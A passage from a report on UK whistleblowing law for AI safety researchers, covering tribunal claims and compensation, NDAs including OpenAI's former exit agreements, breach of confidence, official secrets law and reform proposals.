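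Earlier criticisms can also count against a researcher. Before the bank dismissed Kong, its head of HR drew up a briefing that listed nine other incidents or pieces of feedback and called her "dogmatic in her approach". An AI company could easily say the same of a researcher who has objected to several launches.

An employer can treat some conduct separately from the disclosure itself, and the Court of Appeal gave the example of hacking into the employer's computer system to prove a concern. An AI company could dismiss a safety researcher for breaching security if they got round access controls to copy test logs or ran a dangerous test without permission, even if the logs proved them right.

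Whistleblowers can lose their claims even when they have done nothing wrong. In *Fecitt*, an earlier case that the court followed, nurses correctly reported that a colleague was exaggerating his qualifications. Working relationships broke down, and the NHS trust redeployed two of the nurses and removed the third. The trust won because the tribunal accepted that it had acted to fix a dysfunctional workplace. An AI company might make the same argument after breaking up a safety team that no longer got on with the product team.

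Kong did win an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, and the tribunal refused to reduce her compensation because of how she had spoken to Harding. According to *Employment tribunal claims* (Ollivent, 2026), the length of service required for an ordinary claim will fall from two years to six months in January 2027, and the cap on compensation will be removed. An employee in Kong's position will then lose much less by failing to prove that whistleblowing was the principal reason for dismissal. Section 103A will still matter to employees with less than six months' service and to anyone who needs interim relief.

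### Deadlines and interim relief

Workers used to have three months, less a day, to bring a claim. The law firm Osborne Clarke confirms that a six-month limit for most tribunal claims, provided for by the Employment Rights Act 2025, came into force on 1 October 2026. The longer limit applies only if the employer's act, or the last in a series of acts, occurred on or after that date (Stevens & Bolton, *Employment tribunal time limits to double from October 2026*, 2026). If the company excluded the researcher from meetings in September 2026 and cut their bonus in October, the researcher has six months to claim over the bonus but only three months to claim over the meetings, unless they can show that the two acts were part of a series.

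The extra time should help people who want to finish an internal grievance first. In the Department for Business and Trade's 2025 review, whistleblowers said that grievances often outlasted the old limit, and one said having to file early had turned the dispute adversarial. Claimants must usually contact Acas, a public body that tries to settle workplace disputes, before they go to a tribunal.

An employee who is dismissed for whistleblowing can apply for interim relief, an emergency order that keeps them in their job, or at least on full pay, until the final hearing. They must apply within seven days of the dismissal, though the government is consulting on extending this to 14. They have to show a "pretty good chance" of proving both that they made a protected disclosure and that it caused the dismissal. Freeths' *Employment Tribunal statistics* reports that most applications fail. In June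 2026, the tribunals' presidents warned in guidance that applicants will struggle if the employer has an apparently good alternative reason for the dismissal, unless they have clear evidence that it was not the real one.

The researcher in the evaluation example would have a stronger case here in variant A, where they can point to a broken legal duty and perhaps to an email from a manager demanding their removal because of the report. In variant C, they would also need a pretty good chance of persuading the tribunal that a small probability of mass deaths "endangers" people, and a judge at an urgent hearing is unlikely to decide that in their favour.

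Each tribunal now receives about 20 applications for interim relief a month, up from about 20 a year. *Interim Relief Applications* (2026), by the barristers' chambers 5 Essex, attributes the rise largely to AI tools that write applications at no cost. An order is also worth more than it used to be, because tribunals are already listing some hearings for 2030 and the employer may have to pay the employee's salary until then.

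### How claims end

People often say that only 3 per cent of whistleblowing claims succeed. The figure is real, but it leaves out most of what happens to claims. The barrister Joseph England (2023), in *‘Only 3% of whistleblowing claims are successful at hearing’*, sets out the official outcomes for 2020–21:

| Outcome | Share of 1,961 whistleblowing claims |
| --- | --- |
| Settled through Acas | 33% |
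| Withdrawn, including after other settlements | 28% |
| Dismissed following withdrawal | 11% |
| Lost at a hearing | 10% |
| Struck out | 10% |
| Won at a hearing | 3% |
| Dismissed at a preliminary hearing | 2% |
| Won by default judgment | 1% |
| Dismissed on a judge's initial review | 1% |
| Other | 1% |

England describes the 1,961 as claims made, but they are probably claims closed, because the government has no figures by type for claims lodged that year. Whistleblowers won about a quarter of the cases that went to a full hearing. Across all types of employment claim, 8 per cent of claimants won at a hearing and 5 per cent lost, so whistleblowers did worse at hearings than claimants overall.

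The Department for Business and Trade's review gives a much higher figure, classing 38 per cent of whistleblowing outcomes between April 2014 and March 2021 as favourable to the employee, against 42 per cent for all claims. It almost certainly counted Acas settlements as favourable, since settlements and wins together come to 37 per cent in the table above. But a settlement might be a large payment from an employer that expected to lose, or a small one to a claimant who had run out of money.

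More recent figures are harder to interpret. Ollivent reports that claimants lodged 2,928 whistleblowing claims in 2023/24 and 6,842 in 2024/25. But the official breakdown by type covers only individual claims on the newer of two case management systems (*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly*, 2026), so part of the rise may come from the change of system. Halborns' *More whistleblowing claims, zero success* says that none of 519 whistleblowing cases succeeded between July and September 2025. It doesn't say whether the 519 were all the cases closed or only those that reached a hearing. If they were all the cases closed, a 3 per cent success rate would have produced about 16 wins.

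A low success rate at hearings doesn't show how well the law works. Employers have good reason to settle the strongest claims, so the claims that reach a hearing are weaker on average. Matt Wishart, a lawyer at Halborns who defends employers, says many claims are ordinary grievances that people present as whistleblowing, sometimes because they haven't worked long enough to claim ordinary unfair dismissal. If he is right, the success rate could fall without genuine whistleblowers losing any protection.

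The statistics also leave out anyone whose employer was deterred by the law from retaliating, and anyone who suffered retaliation but felt unable to bring a claim. To measure the law's effect, one would need to know how many people suffer for raising concerns and how many would have suffered without the law, but tribunals don't collect that information.

Still, the figures do show that a claim is poor protection. Claimants can't get legal aid unless they also allege discrimination, and whistleblowers interviewed for the 2025 review described the process as "soul destroying" and "exhausting". The delays are getting worse. At the end of June 2026, tribunals had 70,000 individual claims of all kinds open, 51 per cent more than a year earlier. They had closed 6,100 in the previous three months, and at that rate would need almost three years to clear the backlog even if nobody brought another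 claim.

### What a win is worth

Tribunals can compensate whistleblowers for lost pay, pension and benefits, with no upper limit, and can add a sum for injury to feelings in a detriment claim. The 2025 review cites awards from £100,000 to over £1 million, but also records complaints that awards are low in practice. Typical awards are hard to check because the government has suspended its annual compensation figures while it combines data from the two case systems.

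AI employees often receive part of their pay in shares that vest over time, meaning that they get the shares only if they stay until set dates. A dismissal can therefore cost them more in shares than in salary. The following example assumes that the researcher wins under section 103A, and that:

- they earned £150,000 a year, and the company paid another £15,000 a year into their pension;
- they had unvested shares worth £400,000 when the company dismissed them, half due to vest after one year and half after two, and lost them all on leaving;
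- they find a new job after nine months, with a salary of £120,000, pension contributions of £12,000 and no shares;
- the tribunal accepts that they looked hard enough for work and would otherwise have stayed for two years, and counts their losses over that period.

The calculation leaves out tax, interest, notice pay, injury to feelings and the basic award, which is a smaller sum based mainly on age and length of service. It also assumes that the tribunal makes no deduction for the researcher's conduct.

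| Loss | Shares excluded | Shares discounted by 40% | Shares at full value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine months without work | £123,750 | £123,750 | £123,750 |
| Fifteen months at lower pay | £41,250 | £41,250 | £41,250 |
| Unvested shares | £0 | £240,000 | £400,000 |
| **Total** | **£165,000** | **£405,000** | **£565,000** |

The pay calculation is fairly conventional, but the treatment of the shares is unsettled. The researcher would argue that the shares were a benefit of the job, lost only because of the dismissal. The company might point to a clause in the share plan saying that leavers get no compensation for unvested shares. The researcher could reply that section 203 makes such a clause void. The company would answer that the clause doesn't limit any right under the Act and only defines what the company promised. If an American parent granted the shares, the London subsidiary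 might add that it never promised the shares itself.

The two sides may also disagree about what the shares are worth. Many AI companies are privately owned, so their shares have no daily market price and staff may be able to sell them only when the company allows it. The 40 per cent discount in the table illustrates how a tribunal might allow for this, but it is not an established rate. If the shares doubled in value before a hearing several years later, the researcher would ask for £800,000, while the company would argue for the price on the day of the dismissal.

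These doubts give both sides a reason to settle. The company can offer to let some of the shares vest, which costs it little cash and avoids an argument about what the shares are worth.

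## Confidentiality agreements and what they cannot forbid in the UK

AI researchers normally promise to keep their employer's information secret, and some make further promises when they leave. If the researcher in the evaluation example reports the skipped tests, the company may accuse them of breaking such a promise. But under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act, a term in an agreement between a worker and their employer is void "in so far as it purports to preclude" a protected disclosure (*Part IVA Protected disclosures*, 2024).

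### What section 43J does

Section 43J covers employment contracts, separate non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and settlements. An employer can therefore pay the researcher to drop a tribunal claim, but the settlement can't bar them from making a protected disclosure about the skipped tests.

The words "in so far as" leave the rest of the clause in force. The researcher still can't give the model's code to a rival, or discuss the skipped tests with anyone to whom the disclosure would be unprotected. The same clause may therefore be void if they write to the health secretary about the tests, but binding if they discuss them in a podcast interview.

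The UK Government's *Business facing guidance on non disclosure agreements* (2025) states that an NDA cannot validly stop a worker from whistleblowing. But an employer faces no penalty for writing a clause that is too broad, and a worker who has not read the guidance may believe the clause and keep quiet. Many agreements say that they do not prevent protected disclosures, which helps only if the worker knows what a protected disclosure is.

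When an employee of a testing firm signs an NDA directly with the developer whose model she tests, section 43J applies to that NDA only if the developer counts as her employer, which it often won't. The developer might therefore be able to stop her from making a protected disclosure, even though her own firm can't.

### When the worker guesses wrong

Section 43J covers only protected disclosures, so a worker who fails any of the earlier tests may have no claim against the company and may also be sued by it.

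In variant B, suppose the researcher writes to an MP because they think the company's safety policy is legally binding. If a court decides that the policy was voluntary, that the law doesn't protect this kind of mistake, and that nobody was in danger, the disclosure does not qualify and the researcher has broken their contract. In variant C, the researcher could get every fact right, choose a sensible official and still be in breach, because no court has settled how probable a catastrophe must be before it "endangers" anyone.

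The recipient matters just as much. The confidentiality clause still binds a researcher who emails AISI without meeting the conditions for a wider disclosure.

A company that sues for breach of contract must prove its losses to win substantial damages, which may be difficult. But the loser in an ordinary civil court usually pays much of the winner's legal costs, so even a weak claim is frightening. The company could also ask for an injunction to stop a newspaper publishing. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge should generally not grant one before trial unless the company is likely to win.

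### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams before he resigned in April 2024. He refused to sign the company's exit agreement, as AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts. In a comment on the forum LessWrong on 11 May, he said that refusing had meant giving up shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The shares had already vested, and news outlets valued them at $1.7 million to $2 million.

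On 17 May, Vox published an investigation of the agreements by the journalist Kelsey Piper. The agreements permanently barred signatories from criticising OpenAI, doing anything that might harm its finances or reputation, or mentioning that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, risked losing their vested shares. The ban on mentioning the agreement had kept outsiders from learning how far the restrictions went.

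OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the provisions for taking back shares, though Vox then reported that senior leaders including Altman had approved them. The company told current and former staff that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. It also promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreement and to release former employees from the ban unless it was mutual. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreement, but only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

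Kokotajlo kept his shares and his freedom to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined. Although OpenAI had given up the right to punish criticism, it had not given staff permission to reveal test results.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had been removing similar terms since the start of June and would not enforce the old ones. In January 2026, an index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, scored companies on whether their agreements leave staff free to report safety concerns. Anthropic scored 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google scored 7, and five others, including Meta and xAI, scored 0.

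### How the same terms would fare under English law

British staff face this question too. DeepMind employees have been challenging a lifelong ban on disparaging the company. Suppose the London researcher signs an exit agreement like OpenAI's with their own employer, under English law.

Section 43J would void the ban on criticism if the researcher made a protected disclosure about the skipped tests, but would not give them a general right to criticise. In June 2024 Kokotajlo wrote that he had left OpenAI after "losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly". That statement is an opinion with almost no factual content, so it would not be a qualifying disclosure in the UK, and section 43J would not protect someone who had agreed not to make it.

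The ban on mentioning the agreement would probably also remain partly enforceable, because an NDA is not itself on the statutory list of wrongdoing. The researcher could argue that the company was using the agreement to deliberately conceal a danger, but they would have to show that the danger existed.

The shares raise a harder question, because a clause that takes them away does not literally forbid the researcher to speak. The researcher would argue that a threat to take £1 million "precludes" a disclosure as effectively as a ban does. That seems the better reading, since an employer could otherwise avoid section 43J by penalising disclosures instead of banning them. But an employer could argue that Parliament saw a difference between the two, because the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* voids terms that "preclude" certain disclosures and separately lets ministers extend this to terms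 that impose a "liability" for making them.

If section 43J did not apply, the researcher could rely on the general rule against contractual penalties. In *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the legitimate interest it protects. Taking £1 million of vested shares over one critical post looks disproportionate. The company might reply that silence was a condition of keeping the shares, not a promise with a penalty for breaking it.

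That rule applies only when someone breaks a contract, so it would be little help to someone who refused to sign, as Kokotajlo did. They would have to show that the share plan gave the company no power to cancel vested shares, or that the company had used that power irrationally or in bad faith. They would also struggle to bring a detriment claim, because refusing to promise silence is not a disclosure. Someone whose shares the company cancelled because they had reported the skipped tests would have a much better claim. If the American parent granted the shares under American law, even these arguments might not be available.

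### The newer limits on NDAs

Parliament has recently restricted NDAs that silence victims of crime, harassment and discrimination. The table sets these limits beside section 43J.

| Provision | Who may speak, and about what | To whom | Which agreements | In force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 43J | Workers making a protected disclosure | Any recipient the Act allows | Those between a worker and their employer | Since 1999 |
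| Section 17, current version | Victims of crime, about the crime | Police, lawyers, regulators, support services, close family and a few others | Any signed on or after 1 October 2025 | Since 1 October 2025, in England and Wales |
| Section 17, replacement | Victims and direct witnesses of crime, about the crime or the other party's response | Anyone | Any, though the effect on older agreements is unclear | Due in January 2027 |
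| Section 202A | Workers, about harassment or discrimination or the employer's response | Anyone | Those between a worker and their employer, signed after it takes effect | Due in January 2027, in Great Britain |

Section 17 of the *Victims and Prisoners Act 2024* protects people who are, or reasonably believe they are, victims. It protects them only when they speak for set purposes, such as reporting the crime or getting support, and an NDA can still stop them if their main purpose is publicity. Section 17 does not apply to agreements signed before 1 October 2025 (Meyer, Fuller and Larter, 2025, *Restriction on non-disclosure agreements under s17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act*).

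The UK Government's *Victims freed from silence under NDA reform* called this a temporary measure. Its replacement is in the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April, according to BDBF's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*. The prime minister promised "No exceptions" in a newspaper article quoted in LBC's *Burnham calls for ‘watershed moment’ as Government seeks to stop NDAs*, but the UK Government's *Victims and Courts Bill Explanatory Notes* describe a power for ministers to make exceptions for certain NDAs.

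Section 24 of the *Employment Rights Act 2025* adds section 202A to the *Employment Rights Act 1996*. In April 2026, the UK Government's *Make Work Pay* (2026) opened a consultation on "excepted agreements", NDAs that would remain valid under certain conditions, such as when a worker wants confidentiality. In late November, 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* announced that the restrictions on NDAs for both workers and victims of crime would take effect in January. Eastern Eye's *Burnham moves to curb gagging orders after Brand conviction* reported that the consultation's result was still awaited.

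### Whether the newer limits help AI staff

Neither limit helps the researcher in the evaluation example. Skipping the tests may not be a crime, and even if it were, the researcher would not be its victim. If criminals later used the model to defraud someone, the victim could speak about the fraud, but the researcher would not gain a right to reveal what the company knew.

Section 202A covers harassment only in the sense used in equality law. If a manager bullies the researcher for objecting to a launch, this counts as harassment only if the bullying is sexual or relates to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. The UK Government consultation also says it does not concern NDAs protecting trade secrets or sensitive commercial information.

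Section 202A could matter a great deal for one kind of AI harm, which is discrimination by the employer itself, including against people outside the company. Suppose an AI developer uses its own model to screen job applicants, and an engineer finds that it unlawfully rejects more women than men. Under a new NDA, the engineer could tell a journalist about the discrimination without first finding a gateway or proving that going to the press was reasonable. If a bank used the model to screen its own applicants, the discrimination would be the bank's, and section 202A would not normally help the developer's staff.

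From January, an NDA could therefore leave an AI worker freer to report a biased recruitment tool than a model that might help kill thousands of people. Section 202A only removes the contractual ban, so the worker would still need whistleblowing or equality law to challenge a dismissal.

### Breach of confidence

A researcher whose disclosure falls outside section 43J may still have a defence if the company sues over the confidential information. Employees owe a duty of confidence under both their contracts and the general law, but courts can refuse to enforce it when disclosure is in the public interest.

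The case closest to variant C is *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984). Two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents that cast doubt on the accuracy of a machine police used to breath-test drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish because innocent people might be convicted. The court did not require the manufacturer to have done anything wrong.

Under this defence, a judge weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in confidentiality. The judge can consider a 2 per cent chance of thousands of deaths without first deciding whether anyone is "likely" to be endangered, so in this respect the defence suits AI risk better than the statutory list. The judge will also consider who received the information, so telling an official may be justified when telling a newspaper is not.

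The researcher can't predict the result of that weighing, and an exit agreement can weaken their case. In *ABC v Telegraph Media Group* (2018), the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped a newspaper from publishing allegations of misconduct against a businessman. Employees had signed NDAs when they settled their complaints, and the court gave weight to the independent legal advice they had received. A researcher who took advice and accepted money for silence would face the same difficulty.

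Even a successful defence to breach of confidence does not entitle the researcher to compensation for losing their job. Nor does the defence help someone who criticises a company using only public facts, because they may have broken a promise not to disparage it without revealing any secret.

### Trade secrets

The company might also call its test records trade secrets, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that the company has taken reasonable steps to protect. Its testing methods could easily qualify, but the mere fact that it did not run a test is less clearly a trade secret.

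The UK's 2018 trade secrets regulations implemented an EU directive that has an exception for revealing "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest. "Misconduct" could plausibly include the breach of safety policy in variant B, but it is harder to apply to variant C, where the company broke no rule.

The UK did not copy this exception into its regulations. The regulations make disclosing a trade secret unlawful when it is a breach of confidence, so a researcher with a good public interest defence should be able to defend both claims. *Lion Laboratories* is therefore more useful in variant C than the directive's wording. Under either rule, the researcher would be wise to reveal that the tests are missing, but not how the company designs them.

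### Lawyers who draft improper clauses

Section 43J does not punish the employer, but the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can discipline a solicitor who drafts an improper clause. In a warning notice on NDAs, it told solicitors in England and Wales not to use them to prevent or deter people from making protected disclosures, reporting crimes to the police or reporting misconduct to a regulator.

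Under the notice, people must also be able to discuss the agreement with legal, tax and medical advisers who owe them confidentiality, as Farrer & Co's *New restriction on enforceability of NDAs against victims of crime* explains. This helps a researcher who needs advice before knowing whether their concern qualifies.

The word "deter" plainly covers a threat to take someone's shares, whereas a court might have to decide whether such a threat "precludes" a disclosure. A London solicitor who adapted OpenAI's old exit agreement for British staff, without an exception for whistleblowing, could therefore face discipline even if nobody challenged the agreement in court. The SRA regulates in-house solicitors as well as those at law firms, but it has no power over an American lawyer who is not also a solicitor, or over a human resources manager who copies the clause from a template.

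## Official secrets and national security in the UK

A criminal secrecy law can stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, even though a confidentiality clause cannot. Under section 43B(3) of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a disclosure does not qualify for protection if the worker "commits an offence by making it". The worker could then go to prison, would have no whistleblowing claim if the employer dismissed them, and could not rely on section 43J to override their NDA.

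The subsection doesn't mention a conviction, so a tribunal may have to decide for itself whether the worker committed an offence, even if nobody has charged them. Making the disclosure must also itself be the offence. A researcher who hacks into a colleague's account to copy test logs commits a crime by getting the logs, but not necessarily by telling a manager what they show.

Knowingly disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it can also be a crime, so a researcher who attaches users' chat logs to a leak may commit an offence. Unlike official secrets law, data protection law has a public interest defence. Someone with a defence commits no offence, so the disclosure can still qualify for whistleblower protection.

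Section 193 of the same Act separately excludes people who work for MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. They can't bring a whistleblowing claim even over a lawful disclosure, such as a memo to a manager about an untested AI tool. AISI is not an intelligence service, so the exclusion does not cover its ordinary staff. An intelligence officer on loan to AISI might have to argue about which body they were really working for.

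### The Official Secrets Act 1989

The *Official Secrets Act 1989* sets different rules for different people and subjects.

| Who discloses | Subject | Harm that prosecutors must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence staff and "notified" people | Security or intelligence | None |
| Crown servants and government contractors | Security or intelligence | Actual or likely damage to the intelligence services' work |
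| Crown servants and government contractors | Defence | Actual or likely harm to the armed forces, British interests abroad or British citizens abroad |
| Crown servants and government contractors | International relations, or confidences from other states and international organisations | Actual or likely harm to British interests or citizens abroad |
| Crown servants and government contractors | Information useful to criminals | That the disclosure leads to a crime, helps a prisoner escape or hinders an investigation, or is likely to |
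| Crown servants and government contractors | Phone tapping and similar operations under warrant | None |
| Anyone who receives these secrets through a leak or in confidence | Any of the above | For the first three subjects, damage that the person knew or should have known about; otherwise as above |

Crown servants include ministers, civil servants, police officers and members of the armed forces. A government contractor is anyone who supplies them with goods or services, or works for a company that does. The Official Secrets Act applies to both groups whether or not they have "signed" it.

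A minister can also apply the stricter rule for intelligence staff to someone by serving them a written notice, which lasts five years and can be renewed. The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2019) give the example of lawyers who see sensitive material in their work.

The maximum sentence is two years. Defendants can argue that they had no reason to think the information fell under one of these subjects or, where the offence requires harm, that disclosing it would be harmful. They can also argue that they reasonably believed they had permission, but not that the public needed to know.

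Most prosecutions need the Attorney General's consent, and *The Official Secrets Acts and Official Secrecy*, a House of Commons Library briefing, puts the number of prosecutions at fewer than one a year. But a Crown servant caught leaking sensitive information will almost certainly lose their job even without a prosecution, according to a chapter on media law published by Oxford University Press. If they bring a whistleblowing claim, the employer can rely on section 43B(3).

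### Shayler and the official channels

David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997 and said he had acted in the public interest. The trial judge ruled that this was no defence. The summary of the Court of Appeal's decision in *Regina v Shayler* records that Parliament considered and rejected such a defence when it passed the Official Secrets Act 1989.

Shayler argued that the ban violated his right to freedom of expression. The House of Lords disagreed in *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002) because the ban was not absolute. A former officer could take concerns to senior officials, ministers or the police. He could also ask for permission to tell someone else, and ask a court to review a refusal.

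That reasoning depends on the channels working. According to CaseMine, Shayler's side argued that they did not work in practice, and that he could hardly challenge a refusal in court without revealing the material he needed permission to reveal. The judges answered that courts could adapt their procedures for very sensitive evidence. *Official secrets and the powerful disinfectant* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2011) recounts that Lord Bingham also wanted a "bright line" so that everyone in the services knew where they stood. An officer who sees one part of an operation may badly misjudge what a leak would damage. But the same rule applies even when the people who control the channels are the ones who did wrong.

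The judgment concerned intelligence staff and material from phone tapping. It does not settle whether the same reasoning would justify convicting a civil servant or a journalist. According to the blog, that reasoning probably does not suit journalists, because they would have to seek authorisation from the body they were investigating.

### Two prosecutions that collapsed

Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegations before the Iraq war. *The Observer* published it in March 2003, and prosecutors charged her that November. Her lawyers planned to argue necessity, a general criminal defence for people who break the law to prevent death or serious injury. They also asked for the government's legal advice on the war. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, and she went free. The Attorney General told Parliament that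 prosecutors could not disprove necessity on the facts of her case.

Because the case never went to trial, it doesn't establish that leakers can rely on the defence of necessity. The Court of Appeal in *Shayler* had accepted that the defence could apply in principle, but only to an imminent threat to people the defendant could at least describe. The House of Lords did not decide the point. Someone who believes that an AI model creates a 2 per cent chance of mass deaths at some unknown time would struggle to meet the Court of Appeal's test.

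The other case concerned Derek Pasquill, a Foreign Office civil servant accused of leaking documents to *The Observer* and the *New Statesman*, some of them about the secret transfer of terrorist suspects. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2008, shortly before his trial, after internal documents undermined their claim that the leaks had been damaging. A requirement to prove damage can therefore protect people in practice, but Gun did not have that protection because she was a member of GCHQ.

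### The National Security Act 2023

The National Security Act 2023 created much more serious offences aimed at spying. Under section 1, a person can get a life sentence for disclosing "protected information", which covers anything the government restricts, or could be expected to restrict, to protect the UK's safety or interests. The person must know, or have reason to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to those interests. Section 2 carries up to 14 years in prison for the unauthorised disclosure of commercially valuable trade secrets, which could include an AI company's model weights or testing methods.

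Both offences also require a link to a foreign power. The link exists if the person acts for or on behalf of a foreign power and knows, or ought to know, that they are doing so, or if they intend to benefit one. Acting on a foreign power's behalf includes acting under its direction, with its funding or in collaboration with it.

An ordinary leak to a British newspaper need not meet this condition. The newspaper is not a foreign power, and the researcher is acting on their own initiative to warn the public. The researcher may expect foreign governments to read the article without intending to help them. That argument would be harder to make if the researcher published the weights of a powerful model, since foreign states would almost certainly use them.

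Friendly governments count as foreign powers too. If the London researcher sends confidential testing methods to an American federal agency at its request, section 2 could apply on a literal reading, even though the agency regulates the parent company. A prosecution seems unlikely, since the Attorney General would have to consent. But if the disclosure were an offence, section 43B(3) would also remove the researcher's employment protection. They need legal advice before sending such material abroad.

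### Three AI workers

**A tester at AISI** is a civil servant and therefore a Crown servant, but not everything they know is an official secret. If they discover that a developer skipped its biological weapons tests, that fact may not fall under any of the Act's subjects. It might if the tester learned it through work in support of GCHQ or from a confidential American government memo, but prosecutors would then normally have to show damage. The Act is more likely to cover the prompts that made a model produce a recipe for anthrax, because publishing them could help someone commit a crime.

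If the Act covers the information, a Crown servant may disclose it only in accordance with their official duty. PIDA's list of prescribed persons does not change this. MPs are on the list, but a tester who emails an MP a damaging secret without permission commits an offence and so loses PIDA's protection. The Act has no general exception for lawyers either, so the tester should get clearance before showing a lawyer secret material.

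The tester therefore depends heavily on channels inside government. Protect says that the Civil Service Commission, which can hear complaints about breaches of the civil service code, often sends cases back to the department concerned. In a 2024 survey cited by Protect, only 51 per cent of civil servants thought it safe to challenge how their organisation did things. Josie Stewart's win after going to the BBC is little help to a tester whose information is secret. If the leak was a crime, a tribunal does not consider whether it was reasonable.

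**A developer's employee on a classified contract** is a government contractor. Suppose an engineer adapts a model to help the Ministry of Defence identify targets, and finds that it often mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. The Act's definition of defence includes military equipment and research on it, so leaking these results would be an offence if the leak were damaging. The engineer can still raise the problem with the people responsible for the contract, if doing so is part of the job and breaks no official restriction. Because such an internal report is lawful, it can be a protected disclosure.

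The Act covers only what the engineer learns through the government work. If the engineer learns outside that work that the company skipped tests on its public chatbot, the ordinary whistleblowing rules apply. The two kinds of information are harder to separate if the military version is built on the same model and has the same flaw. The engineer might then be able to describe the public model's flaw lawfully, but not its effect on the military system, and should get advice before deciding what to disclose.

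**An employee with no government link**, like the researcher in the evaluation example, is mostly outside the Act. The company's test results are not official secrets just because they concern weapons, even if they could be extremely dangerous if misused.

If AISI briefs the researcher in confidence about a terrorist group's attempts to misuse the model, the Official Secrets Act covers that briefing. The researcher can lawfully pass the information to a Crown servant whose job is to deal with it, such as someone at AISI, but PIDA protects that disclosure poorly because AISI does not appear to be a prescribed person. PIDA makes it relatively easy to tell an MP, but a damaging disclosure to an MP could be a crime under the Official Secrets Act.

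### The Law Commission's proposals

The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended a public interest defence to charges under the 1989 Act in its 2020 review of official secrecy. Defendants would have to prove that it was in the public interest for the recipient to have the information, and that the way they disclosed it was in the public interest too. The Commission also proposed an independent commissioner with legal powers to investigate concerns that people could not lawfully raise elsewhere.

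Other recommendations would have made the law stricter. The Commission thought the two-year maximum sentence was too short for the worst leaks, though it did not suggest a new figure. It also wanted the offence to cover government contractors who are not British citizens and who leak from abroad. At present, they commit an offence only if they leak in the UK, so an American engineer working on a British defence contract in California would not commit this offence by leaking from there.

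In a 2021 consultation on state threats, the Home Office objected that someone with access to secrets can rarely judge whether the benefits of disclosure outweigh the risks. It also argued that a trial would come too late to undo the damage if they judged wrongly, and that prosecutors might have to reveal more secrets to explain why a leak was harmful. Parliament then passed the National Security Act 2023 without the defence or the commissioner.

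The Home Office's concern about irreversible harm is reasonable and applies to AI, where a leaked jailbreak can spread within hours. Its concern about trials is weaker because courts can already exclude the public from most of the proceedings. The two proposals work best together. A commissioner would give people somewhere safer to go than the press, and a jury could be sceptical of anyone who hadn't tried it. To investigate complaints about AISI credibly, the commissioner would need technical staff from elsewhere.

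A public interest defence would also affect employment claims. If the defence applied, the worker would have committed no offence, so section 43B(3) would not exclude the disclosure. They would still have to meet PIDA's other conditions, and intelligence staff would still have no claim unless Parliament also changed section 193.

### The Public Office (Accountability) Bill

The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, known as the Hillsborough Law, responds to the police cover-up after 97 football fans died in a crush at Hillsborough stadium in 1989. The Commons passed it unanimously in July 2026 (AP, 2026), after a dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services. It was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026).

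The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) describe the version of the bill that reached the Lords, which would require public bodies and officials to volunteer relevant information to inquiries and inquests. Deliberately or recklessly obstructing them could carry up to two years in prison. The duty would also cover some private companies, including contractors whose services to a public body significantly affected the public. If an NHS chatbot gave advice that killed patients, an inquiry could therefore demand the developer's test records.

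This duty does not override other laws, including the Official Secrets Act. Intelligence officers with secret information relevant to an inquiry would give it to the head of their service, who would normally have to pass it on. This process only supplies evidence to existing inquiries, so officers could not use it to raise a first warning. It would also be awkward for an officer whose concern was about the head of the service.

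The bill does less for whistleblowers directly. Public bodies would have to adopt a code of ethics explaining how staff can make protected disclosures. In January, Protect asked MPs to require a list of people whom staff could approach in confidence, but no such list appears in the July notes. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Debate* called the bill a missed opportunity to recognise whistleblowers' role in holding officials to account.

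Its new offence of misleading the public could be more useful to an AISI tester than the code. An official would commit it by being significantly or repeatedly dishonest about a matter of public concern, in a way that is seriously improper and causes or could cause harm. If officials knowingly announced that a model had passed safety tests that nobody had run, the tester could report a likely crime without having to prove that the model endangers people. The offence would not normally help the researcher at a private developer, because it covers only public bodies and officials.

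## Proposals to reform UK whistleblowing law

In March 2023, the Conservative government began reviewing whether the whistleblowing framework was meeting its original aims. It commissioned Grant Thornton, whose researchers interviewed whistleblowers and others, ran focus groups and read the existing studies. Grant Thornton's *Review of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* (2025) came out a year after Labour took power. The review led to a consultation in October 2026, but Parliament has not yet changed the law in response.

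### What the 2025 review suggested

The review collected suggestions without choosing between them, and some contradict each other. The list published by the Department for Business and Trade includes both extending protection to people outside any organisation and limiting such extensions. It also includes both a statutory code on the public interest test and abolition of the test. The most radical suggestion was to take whistleblowing out of employment law. *Whistleblowing*, a summary by the law firm Hill Dickinson, also lists proposals for a central whistleblowing body and a body to investigate concerns. BDBF's *Government publishes outcome of whistleblowing law review highlighting areas for future reform* covers suggestions on redress, including time limits, the burden of proof, costs and fines. Parliament has since extended the time limit for most claims to six months.

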